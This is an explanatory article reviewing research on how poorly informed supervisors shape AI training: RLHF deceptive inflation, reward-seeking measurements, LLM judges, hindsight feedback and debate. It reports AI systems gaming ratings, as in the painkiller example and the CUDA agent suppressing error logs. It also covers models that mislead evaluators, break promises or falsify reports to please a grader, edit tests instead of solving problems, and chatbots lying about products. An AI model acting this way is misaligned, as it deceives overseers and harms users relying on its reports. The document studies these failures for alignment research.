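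Now suppose the ratings come from a follow-up call in which patients report whether they are better, and 80% of these reports are right. The correct treatment gets a good report 80% of the time and the wrong treatment gets one 20% of the time, so the AI still learns to give every patient the correct treatment.

Finally, suppose the AI can also give a painkiller that cures nobody but leads to a good report 95% of the time. It learns to give the painkiller to everyone. The AI's average rating rises from 0.80 to 0.95, and the share of patients it cures falls from 100% to zero.

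### Missing, noisy and influenced observations

In the first case, the supervisor lacks the observation that separates the two groups of patients, so the reward can't depend on it and the AI's knowledge is wasted. A more accurate test or a million more patients wouldn't help.

Noise is much less harmful. If a treatment cures a patient with probability $c$, its average rating from the follow-up calls is

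$$0.2 + 0.6\,c.$$

This always increases with $c$, so the best treatment still gets the best average rating, and the errors only slow learning down. With perfect reports, the AI could compare the two treatments for a disease by trying each once. With 80% accuracy, the wrong treatment is rated at least as well as the right one 36% of the time after one try of each, but only about 0.3% of the time after ten tries of each.

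The formula holds only if the errors are independent of the treatment, given whether it worked. The painkiller breaks this condition because it affects the reports without affecting the disease. An audit might miss the problem. Auditors who checked only patients given the two ordinary treatments would find that 80% of reports were right, but after the painkiller only 5% are. Training favors whatever gets high ratings, so it tends to select for errors of this kind even if they were rare in the original data. This can happen without the AI intending to deceive anyone, and more data only makes the painkiller's advantage clearer.

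A better-informed critic would not fix this, because a critic learns to predict the reward. Even with the test result and a full medical record, it would correctly predict an average rating of 0.8 for the right treatment. When the AI tried the painkiller, the rating would exceed that prediction by 0.15 on average, so the algorithm would make the painkiller more likely. A privileged teacher trained on the same ratings would not help either, because it would demonstrate giving the painkiller.

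### What looks good to the supervisor

Lang and colleagues analyse this problem for *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of the learner's attempts, developers fit a reward model that predicts these choices, and the learner then trains on the reward model. We write $B(s \mid o)$ for a person's belief about the full sequence of states $s$ after seeing observations $o$. The person tends to choose the attempt with the higher expected return under this belief, and does so more reliably when the difference is larger.

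If each sequence of states always produces the same observations $O(s)$, the choices reveal the *observed return*, up to a constant:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(s))}\bigl[G(s')\bigr].$$

An attempt's observed return is how good it looks to the supervisor, while its true return, $G(s)$, is how good it is. With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF finds the policy with the highest average observed return, $J_{\text{obs}}$, instead of the one with the highest average true return, $J$.

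Lang and colleagues then separate two kinds of mistake. The *overestimation error* $E^+$ is the amount by which an attempt looks better than it is, and the *underestimation error* $E^-$ is the amount by which it looks worse. Both are zero when the person judges the attempt correctly. Compared with the truly best policy, a policy shows

- *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher observed return;
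- *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true return.

Overjustification means giving up too much to make a good impression. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done. The advisor ends up better informed, but they have no time left to plan the next steps.

Their main theorem states that if RLHF prefers a policy that isn't truly optimal to one that is, the policy it prefers must show at least one of these faults. The reason is short. Averaging the errors over a policy's attempts gives

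$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar E^+ - \bar E^-.$$

The chosen policy has a lower $J$ than the best one but a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$. So either its overestimation error is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimation error is lower, which is overjustification.

### An agent that hides its errors

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on the graphics card. The driver is worth 1 point, a working CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also add a command that suppresses error messages. If it does and the installation fails, the person loses a further $r$ points, because a hidden failure is worse than a visible one.

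The person sees only the log. If the agent hides a failure, the log doesn't mention CUDA and is identical to the log from stopping after installing the driver. Let $p_H$ be the probability the person assigns, on seeing such a log, to the agent having hidden a failure. Here are the true and observed returns for two cases, both with $r = 1$.

| What the agent does after the driver | True return, likely success | Observed return, likely success | True return, unlikely success | Observed return, unlikely success |
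|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the "likely" case, CUDA has a 50% chance of installing correctly, and the person's suspicion, $p_H$, is also 50%. The agent should install it with any errors visible, but RLHF teaches it to hide them, which is deceptive inflation, because hiding them looks better to the person. The person deducts 5 points for a visible failure but only $p_H(5 + r)$, or 3 points here, for a silent log. Hiding errors stops helping the agent when $p_H$ is above $5/(5+r)$, which is 83% here.

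But more suspicion doesn't always solve the problem. In the "unlikely" case, the chance of success is 10% and the suspicion is 90%. The agent should stop after installing the driver, but the supervisor would then suspect it of hiding a failed CUDA installation. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail and leave the errors visible, which is an example of overjustification. Lang and colleagues show that no level of suspicion would fix this whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one third. If the agent tries to install CUDA and hides errors, the log either looks the same as if it had stopped or contains a success, so stopping can never look best to the supervisor. In experiments with a simulated human, standard RLHF chose the policies that the table predicts in both cases.

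The gap between true and observed returns would disappear if the person knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly. A person who knew that the agent always installs CUDA and hides errors would read every silent log as a failure and value that policy at its true 3 points in the first case. Lang and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic. Raters normally judge separate attempts, and the policy changes during training.

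### Can developers correct for what the supervisor believes?

The problem comes partly from how developers interpret the feedback. Standard RLHF treats ratings as judgments of what the learner did, but people can only rate what they think it did. If developers knew the person's beliefs $B$, they could look for a true return function that would produce the observed ratings given those beliefs.

This works only if a single return function fits. Lang and colleagues call the remaining uncertainty the *ambiguity*, and define it as

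$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}.$$

$\ker \mathbf{B}$ contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the person's beliefs, whatever the person observes. $\operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$ contains the return functions that can come from adding up rewards for individual states. A nonzero change in both would alter the goal without altering the feedback. If only the zero change is in both, the feedback determines the returns up to a constant, which doesn't affect the best policy.

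The CUDA example has this problem. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the ratings determine only the average value of the two outcomes. If the person thinks each is equally likely, a value of 10 for both fits the feedback, but so does −80 for a success without suppression and 100 for a success with it. An agent trained on the second pair of values would suppress errors even if the developers had modelled the person's beliefs exactly.

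In the paper's other main example, the feedback is sufficient. An agent installs Python and then NumPy, a numerical library, and a quiet success leaves the same log as skipping NumPy. Developers can still work out the value of skipping NumPy, because it is a sum of rewards for states that also appear in logs with only one explanation. They can then subtract that value from the person's average to find the value of a quiet success.

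Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated human whose beliefs they knew. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of the four settings, while the version that accounted for the human's beliefs found it in three. One of those three successes was luck, since the theory predicted that the feedback would leave some ambiguity about the return function. The researchers also proved that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns if there is no such ambiguity. When there is ambiguity, some return functions that fit the feedback can lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF does.

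Nobody forms a probability distribution over every possible state of a computer, so specifying $B$ for a real person is hopeless. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace it with beliefs about a smaller set of features that people care about. Let $\lambda(\xi)$ list how strongly each feature is really present in an attempt $\xi$, let $\epsilon(o)$ list how strongly the person believes each to be present after observing $o$, and let $R$ list how much the person values each. Then

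$$G(\xi) = \langle \lambda(\xi), R\rangle, \qquad G_{\mathcal O}(o) = \langle \epsilon(o), R\rangle.$$

The developers use the ratings $G_{\mathcal O}$ and the beliefs $\epsilon$ to find $R$, then apply $R$ to the true features. In the hospital example, this would fix both problems, the wasted test and the painkiller. A supervisor who rates treatment A at 0.6 because they think it has a 60% chance of working values a cure at 1, and so does a supervisor who praises the painkiller because they think the patient has recovered. Applying $R$ to the true features gives the painkiller a return of zero, because it cures nobody.

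Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if every real combination of features is a weighted sum of combinations that the person believes they have seen. In their example, a person rates blocks of code for validity, simplicity, syntax errors and security vulnerabilities, and misses a vulnerability in one block. If the person never notices a vulnerability in any other block either, the ratings contain no information about how much the person dislikes them, and a reward that favours vulnerabilities would fit the feedback perfectly.

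Adding one block in which the person does notice a vulnerability solves the problem. For example, suppose they rate valid code at 1 and valid code with a vulnerability they notice at −4. The developers can infer that a vulnerability is worth −5, and correct the rating of the block with the missed vulnerability from 1 to −4. The person has to recognize each kind of problem at least sometimes, but doesn't have to catch every instance.

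The developers still need to know what the code contains and what the person overlooked. Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from the internal representations of a capable AI model. To imitate the person's blind spots, they suggest prompting that model to think like a typical evaluator, fine-tuning it, or using an earlier, less capable version. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, and they haven't tested it. A model prompted to overlook a vulnerability might still represent it internally, and the developers would then wrongly conclude that the person had seen it and approved.

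### When only the AI knows about the danger

Harm can also occur when the reward is right and the AI and its supervisor have the same goal. In Tong (2026), *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, only the supervisor knows how much she values each outcome, and only the AI can observe the quality of the action it is about to take. The AI can act at once or ask first, which carries a penalty. If it asks, the supervisor can trust it or stop it.

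Tong's main example is a warehouse robot that proposes a fast grab from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket is giving way, which the floor operator can't see. For an operator who cares about damage as well as speed, the grab is worth −840 on average if the shelf is faulty and +430 if it is sound. She thinks there is a 30% chance that it is faulty, so she expects

$$0.7 \times 430 - 0.3 \times 840 = 49.$$

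This is positive, so she would let the robot go ahead. If she also treats its question as routine, asking won't change her mind. The robot would lose 100 points by asking and then be told to proceed, so it doesn't ask, and the load falls.

If both sides instead understand that the robot asks only when the shelf is faulty, she infers the danger from the question and stops the grab. The robot assigns equal probability to having this kind of operator and having one who would accept the grab either way. Even so, asking in dangerous cases raises the expected value by 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 points, compared with always going ahead.

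There is thus a region of avoidable harm, which Tong calls a "slab". In this example, it covers every case where two conditions hold:

- The operator's estimate of the danger is at most 430/1,270, or about 34%, so she won't step in on her own judgement.
- The robot thinks there is more than a 100/840 chance, or about 12%, that its operator would want to stop a dangerous grab, so a question that she understood would be worth its cost.

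Repeated rounds can also end the failure. The operator might learn from accidents. A grab from the faulty shelf drops or topples the load 90% of the time and a safe grab never does, so the first accident shows her that the grab was unsafe, but by then the damage is done. Alternatively, the robot can keep asking whenever there is danger, even if she ignores the first question. In Tong's model, she uses that question to update her beliefs for the next round, and can then stop the grab. Because the benefit comes one round late, the robot must be somewhat more confident that she would care for asking to be better than never asking. Tong doesn't work out which combination of the two approaches is best.

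Like the AI that ignored its test, the robot has knowledge that never affects the decision. But the obstacle here is communication, and the remedy works only if the robot and the operator have the same goal. An agent trained to maximize ratings would have an incentive to withhold warnings that lowered them.

### Do people approve more wrong answers after feedback training?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested real people instead of simulated ones. They trained small language models (7 billion parameters each) to answer questions about long passages or to write programs, then asked people to judge answers from before and after the training. Evaluators had three minutes for a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens, and ten minutes for a program, which they could run on their own test cases.

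For the reading task, the researchers used two rewards, one learned from people's judgements of similar answers and one from general preferences on a public chatbot-comparison site. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the problem's two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests. They counted a program as truly correct only if it passed all the tests, an average of 34 per problem.

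| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three settings. The evaluators also became more likely to approve wrong answers. On reading questions the model got wrong both before and after training, their approval rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence from the passage, and wrote programs that failed only on the harder tests.

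These results are a practical example of rising overestimation error. The programming result is less surprising because Wen and colleagues designed that reward to copy the evaluators' limited checks. The general-preference result is more informative, since developers routinely use that kind of data. Both experiments gave evaluators little time and used models that were already small in 2024, so the size of the effect may differ for current systems or evaluators with more time.

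### Does the learner start to aim at the grader?

A model that learns to write convincing wrong answers might have picked up a few persuasive habits, or it might be inferring what the grader will reward and producing that. The second would be more worrying because the model could do the same with new graders and tasks. It is hard to tell which is happening by observing the model's ordinary behaviour. It is also hard to distinguish a model whose goal is to do the task properly from one whose goal is approval, as long as the grader rewards doing the task properly.

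Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate them by changing what the model believes about its grader. They fine-tune two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents state that the grader prefers a feature $f$ and that users or the developer's leadership prefer the opposite. For the other, the preferences are swapped. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy's work has the feature, the measure is

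$$\Delta_f = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants } f) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants the opposite}),$$

where $\operatorname{logit} R = \ln\bigl(R/(1-R)\bigr)$. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The swap matters because a model told only that graders like a certain style might reasonably conclude that users like it too.

Most of the features were harmless points of programming style, like single or double quotation marks. Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one the users and one the company's leadership. The method usually identified whom each model was trained to please, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

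They then applied it to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. The run trained capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training, whether the grader's preference conflicted with users, leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents instead set two of those three against each other, the model's choices changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

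A further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

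The difference between the columns grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, or from about 0.7 to 4.2 on the logit scale. The late checkpoint's 87% is close to its rate before it read any of the documents, so it may already have been acting as if finishing the task was what counted. On a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report, the late checkpoint's behaviour again depended much more on its beliefs about the grader than the earlier checkpoint's did.

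Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to shift towards the grader's preference. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks in which they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problem. On one style feature, one of these models shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for its original version. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for its original version.

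These experiments vary what the model believes about the grader, not what the grader can observe, so they don't test whether a grader with less information causes more reward-seeking. But they do suggest why a poorly informed grader could be dangerous. A model that is honest because it expects the grader to reward honesty loses that reason when it believes the grader can't check. More training tasks may not help, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader wants earns full reward on all of them.

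The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their documents and fine-tuning repeatedly before the method worked reliably, so a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret. Differences between the documents could make a model appear to favour one party, but every checkpoint was given the same documents, so these differences probably don't explain the increase during training.

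## How can a supervisor get the information it lacks?

The supervisor in the treatment example could have looked up the test results, waited to see who recovered, or made the AI argue for its choices. Researchers have tried versions of all three with AI judges and with people. Each can help a great deal, but looking up results requires an accurate record, waiting requires an outcome report that the learner can't influence, and hearing arguments requires a judge who can check them.

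### Why a judge without an answer key has to solve the problem

A judge with no answer key could grade a learner's answer to a maths problem by solving the problem itself. If the learner's answer is 14, the judge approves it if it also gets 14. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) use this idea in a simple model of judging in *Competence, Not Accuracy*. The judge's *competence* $c$ is the probability that its own answer is right. There are $k$ possible answers, and when the judge is wrong, it is equally likely to pick any of the $k-1$ wrong ones.

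If the learner is right, the judge approves with probability $c$. If the learner is wrong, the judge approves only if it makes the same mistake, which has probability $(1-c)/(k-1)$. A standard measure called the AUC combines the two. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect grading gives 1. Here it equals

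$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + c - \frac{1-c}{k-1}\right).$$

With four options and a competence of 0.7, the judge approves 70% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, for an AUC of 0.8. With a competence of 0.25, it approves 25% of each, so its approval doesn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. In general, the judge is useful only if $c$ is above $1/k$, the accuracy of a random guess.

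The formula gives an upper limit, because judges and learners often make the same mistakes, especially if they trained on similar data. If the judge with a competence of 0.7 approved 30% of wrong answers instead of 10%, its AUC would fall to 0.7.

To test the model, Chen and colleagues measured how often Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, could answer questions by itself and how well it graded another model's answers to the same questions.

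| Questions | Judge's own accuracy | Upper limit on AUC | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research maths, five options | 27% | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Factual questions, free answers | 57% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Graduate science, four options | 63% | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The results fit, although the science figure may be too high. Learners get easy questions right more often, so a judge that gave high scores to easy questions would get an AUC above 0.5 without reading any answers. In the first two rows, the researchers removed this effect by comparing only answers to the same question, which they couldn't do for science. The same effect may explain why a weaker judge, Claude Haiku, had an AUC of 0.79 on the science questions, above its limit of 0.69. Or reading a worked answer may have helped it solve the problem.

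A judge's published test scores can overstate its competence. Sonnet scored 84% on the science questions when the researchers counted only the questions it finished, but 63% when they counted unfinished ones as wrong.

Chen and colleagues also let judges decide which changes to keep in another model's written instructions. On maths, final accuracy was 24% with the judge's decisions, 35% with random decisions and 36% with decisions based on the answer key. On factual questions, a judge with an AUC clearly above 0.5 accepted no harmful changes, but rejected so many helpful ones that the final result was no better than with random decisions. These comparisons are rough, with only two or three runs per condition, but they suggest that a judge that can't solve the problems may be worse than no judge.

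The model doesn't cover every kind of judging. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving one, and a judge with a good rubric or relevant evidence may not need to find the answer itself. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to questions with a single answer and judges without such help.

### What the answer key adds

In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) measured how much the answer key helps a judge. Their 755 questions concern perovskite solar cells. Some ask for a figure from a single paper, while others ask for the median efficiency of a group of devices or a trend over several years. The researchers computed the correct answers from a database of 45,441 device records.

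Six question-answering systems, all using the same small language model, produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, then graded every answer under three conditions.

| What the judge has besides the question and answer | Agreement with the true grade | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 99.4% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
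| Passages and database results that the system had used | 86.1% | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Nothing | 84.9% | 11.1% | 30.7% |

Agreement of 84.9% is only 5.3 points higher than the 79.6% a judge would have scored by rejecting every answer. Smaller judges did far worse without the key. Qwen3-14B agreed with the true grades only 55.2% of the time, and it ranked the worst of the six systems first, even though that system answered from memory and was right only 4.2% of the time.

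The passages barely helped Opus because each question had at most eight, too few to confirm a median taken over hundreds of papers. The key is useful because someone has already calculated that median.

One of the six systems could query the database directly, and its wrong answers were especially hard to catch. Opus accepted 46.6% of them without the key, 26.0% when it saw the queries and their results, and 0.8% with the key. The judge-as-solver model doesn't predict so many false approvals, since a judge computing its own answer would rarely get the same wrong figure. Opus couldn't have computed most of these statistics unaided, so it may have accepted figures because they looked plausible.

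A judge can also get the average right while misjudging individual answers. When Opus had the passages, it estimated the systems' overall accuracy at 20.8%, which was almost exactly right because it wrongly accepted about as many answers as it wrongly rejected. These errors wouldn't cancel in training, because the learner would be taught the wrong answers Opus accepted and discouraged from giving the correct ones it rejected.

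A judge with an answer key also inherits the key's errors. In an audit, Han and colleagues found that six of their 755 answers depended on implausibly high efficiencies, many of them from papers about cells tested in indoor or dim light. Six errors would hardly matter here, but a new scientific question may have no records from which to compute a key.

### Training with a judge that has the reference

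A reference solution can also help a judge compare answers that are all partly wrong. *Gained In Translation* (Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to train a 7-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems in 18 languages. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, might struggle to follow a proof in Swahili, but it only had to decide which of two answers was closer to an English solution the researchers gave it. The model being trained never saw the English solution during this stage.

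For each problem, the learner wrote eight answers. The judge compared all 28 pairs in both orders, and each answer's reward from the judge was its average win rate against the other seven. The researchers chose win rates because judges can be inconsistent. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can match all three preferences, but each answer still has a win rate. The learner also received rewards for a correct final answer, the right format and the right language.

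The researchers tested what the reference contributed by pairing reasoning from one attempt with the final answer from another and checking whether the judge preferred the better combination.

| Better answer | Worse answer | Judge's accuracy with the reference | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning, correct result | Wrong reasoning, wrong result | 85.8% | 76.4% |
| Correct reasoning, wrong result | Wrong reasoning, wrong result | 59.9% | 46.5% |
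| Correct reasoning, correct result | Wrong reasoning, correct result | 77.2% | 81.1% |

The second row is the most useful for training, because a beginner rarely gets the final result right, and an answer checker would then give all its attempts the same score. The reference also made the judge's rankings more consistent, with fewer cycles at every group size. But the reference made the judge worse in the third row, perhaps because the judge checked the reasoning less carefully when the result matched.

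The effect on the trained model was small. Its average score over four tests was 64.6 with the privileged judge and 63.5 with an ordinary one. The largest gain was on one of the maths tests, from 53.6 to 56.8, while the general knowledge score fell from 54.7 to 53.7. Both versions also had a reward for correct final answers, so even the model trained with the ordinary judge had another source of information about correctness. The reference might matter more if the reward came only from the judge, but Sutawika and colleagues didn't design their comparison to test that.

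### When a reference doesn't help

Maths problems and database questions have one right answer, but a news article can have many good summaries. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested how well a judge could find the factual errors in machine-written news summaries, and varied what else the judge could read. The scores below are balanced accuracy, which averages the share of wrong sentences the judge flagged and the share of correct sentences it left alone. Guessing scores 0.5.

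| What the judge has besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences flagged as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| A human-written reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| The original article | 0.769 | 31% |
| Both | 0.618 | 70% |

Giving the judge the reference summary helped no more than giving it nothing, and adding the reference to the article removed most of the article's benefit. Suppose an article about a flood covers the deaths, the damage and the cost of repairs, but the reference mentions only the deaths and the damage. If the machine's summary correctly gives the cost, a judge comparing it with the reference flags that sentence as unsupported, even though the article supports it. When the judge had both texts, it seems to have relied mainly on the reference, perhaps because comparing two short summaries is easier than finding a fact in a long article.

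The same aid worked well on short factual questions with a single correct answer. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither aid, 0.852 with the relevant background text and 0.919 with the reference answer. Part of the reference answer's advantage is automatic, since a correct answer will largely repeat it. But the judge also caught slightly more of the wrong answers with the reference than with the background text, 88% compared with 85%. The news result comes from one judge and one collection of summaries, although two repeat runs gave almost the same figures.

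For open-ended work, then, the source material is a better aid than a model answer, provided that the judge can check claims against it. This is easier when a claim depends on one passage, as a news sentence usually does, than when it depends on hundreds of papers, as a median in the solar-cell test did. One passage was enough in an example from Kumar and colleagues. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI system answered that its sources didn't say. A judge that read only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. Given the sources, the judge pointed out that one of them gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

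A stronger judge didn't make up for the missing source. The researchers tested three judges on 1,100 factual claims, and the most expensive cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. The worst judge with the source had a balanced accuracy of 0.775, compared with 0.587 for the best judge without it.

Advice from a judge without the relevant information can even be harmful. In another experiment, models revised their own responses to prompts with strict requirements, such as a word limit. Their first responses met 84% of the requirements. Advice from a judge that had read only the response lowered this to 70%, while an instruction to revise without any advice raised it to 87%. The harm was nearly as great when the judge could read the user's request and lacked only the requirements.

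### Waiting for the outcome

A supervisor without a record can sometimes wait and see what happens. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies chatbots that know more than the people they advise. In the main example, a customer wants 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see the features of the three televisions on sale. If none of them has 8K, an honest chatbot will disappoint the customer, but a dishonest one can say that two of them do and get a high rating at the end of the conversation. The customer then discovers the problem after delivery.

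The customer's rating at the end of the conversation depends on a prediction, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. *Hindsight feedback* delays the rating until the customer has experienced the result. In a simplified form of Liang and colleagues' notation, $z$ is the customer's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ is the true state of the world, including the product's features, and $U(s,z)$ is how well things turn out. The two kinds of feedback then measure

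$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\bigl[U(s,z)\bigr], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\bigl[U(s,z)\bigr].$$

In both cases, the conversation affects what the customer buys, because $U$ depends on $z$. But the first case averages over the customer's beliefs about the products, $b(\cdot \mid z)$, which the chatbot can change by lying. The second averages over a distribution $P$ that doesn't depend on what the chatbot said.

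Letting real customers make bad purchases would be slow and unfair to them, so Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes. One language model played the customer, chose a product or none, found out whether the choice met the requirement, and then rated the chatbot. The researchers also calculated the customer's true utility. It was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that lacked the required feature. For a suitable product it was positive, reaching 1 if the customer paid the lowest available price. These are the results for a chatbot with 7 billion parameters:

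| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction (from −1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Simulated hindsight, with a 70-billion-parameter model as simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Simulated hindsight, with the chatbot's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Immediate feedback produced customers who were very happy but had bought the wrong things. The last row shows that the simulator doesn't have to be more capable than the learner. The simulator made more mistakes than the larger model, but those mistakes didn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so exaggerating gave the chatbot no advantage.

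The researchers then tested two slightly larger chatbots, one trained on immediate feedback and one on hindsight, on 200 people. At the end of the conversation, their average ratings were almost identical, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After buyers found out whether their product met the requirement, the first chatbot's average fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. Among buyers who used the first chatbot, 64% wanted to return the product, compared with 23% for the second. Developers who collected only the ratings from the end of the conversation would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot, which was the one trained on hindsight.

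The argument fails if the learner can affect the report of the outcome. The follow-up calls in the treatment example were a form of hindsight feedback, and the AI still learned to give the painkiller. Something similar would probably happen with a shopping chatbot that wrote the specification sheet customers check after delivery, or a software agent that wrote the logs its supervisor reads the next day. In Liang and colleagues' simulations, a fixed table of product features determines whether a purchase was suitable, and the chatbot can't edit it. Developers who use real outcomes would also need measurements that the learner can't influence.

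Some outcomes also take too long to appear. Liang and colleagues prove that if the rater waits $N$ steps, the difference in value between two policies can be wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight of each step relative to the one before and $\bar r - \underline r$ is the range of possible rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible difference is 10. After 10 steps the error could still be 3.1, and after 50 steps it is below 0.05. If later consequences matter nearly as much as early ones, as they do for a bridge or a drug with delayed side effects, the wait would have to be much longer.

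Real outcomes can provide information that nobody had beforehand. For example, a supervisor can check a forecast of next month's rainfall once the month is over. Simulated outcomes can't provide such information, because a simulator has only what its developers gave it or what it learned in training. Real outcomes may never settle some questions, such as whether a plan that nobody carried out would have worked.

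### Debate over a hidden passage

The learner often has the missing information, but its answers can mislead a supervisor who simply asks for it. In a debate between two models, each has an incentive to expose the other's false claims.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* tested this in 2024 with questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens. Only the debaters, two copies of GPT-4 Turbo, could read the story. They argued for three rounds and could quote from it. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations.

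The main comparison was *consultancy*, in which a single model, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
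| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Model judges became less accurate when the researchers made consultants more persuasive by generating many arguments and keeping the most convincing. Making debaters more persuasive had the opposite effect. The debater with the correct answer gained more from the extra skill, probably because the story contained more evidence for its side.

This design relies heavily on verified quotations. The debaters find the relevant passages, which give the judge facts from the story that neither debater could have invented. Many disagreements have no equivalent evidence. For example, no single quotation can establish that a long proof is valid or that a research plan is sensible.

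Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues got mixed results with debate on tasks without an information gap, so it remained unclear whether debate could also make up for a capability gap.

### Debate when everyone can see the problem

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests that harder case on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution and argues for it. A second copy of the model, the critic, decides for itself whether the solution is right and explains why. A weaker model then reads the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judges whether the solution is correct.

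The baseline, *open consultancy*, is the same process without the critic. It is a fairer comparison than the 2024 one because no model has to defend an answer other than its own. The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and wrong solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate (points) | Correct verdicts where the judge checked for itself, in debate |
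|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two changes are not. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first gain fell to 7.3 points, so its exact size depends on the prompt's wording.

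In the successful pairs, the critic was better at recognizing correct and wrong solutions than the judge was on its own, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check, for example by running through the input that was supposed to break the program. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judge often just summarized what the two sides had said. The gpt-oss judge checked the solution for itself in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy but in only 31% under debate. The study can't show which of the two conditions matters more, because it had only five pairs and the two unsuccessful ones met neither condition.

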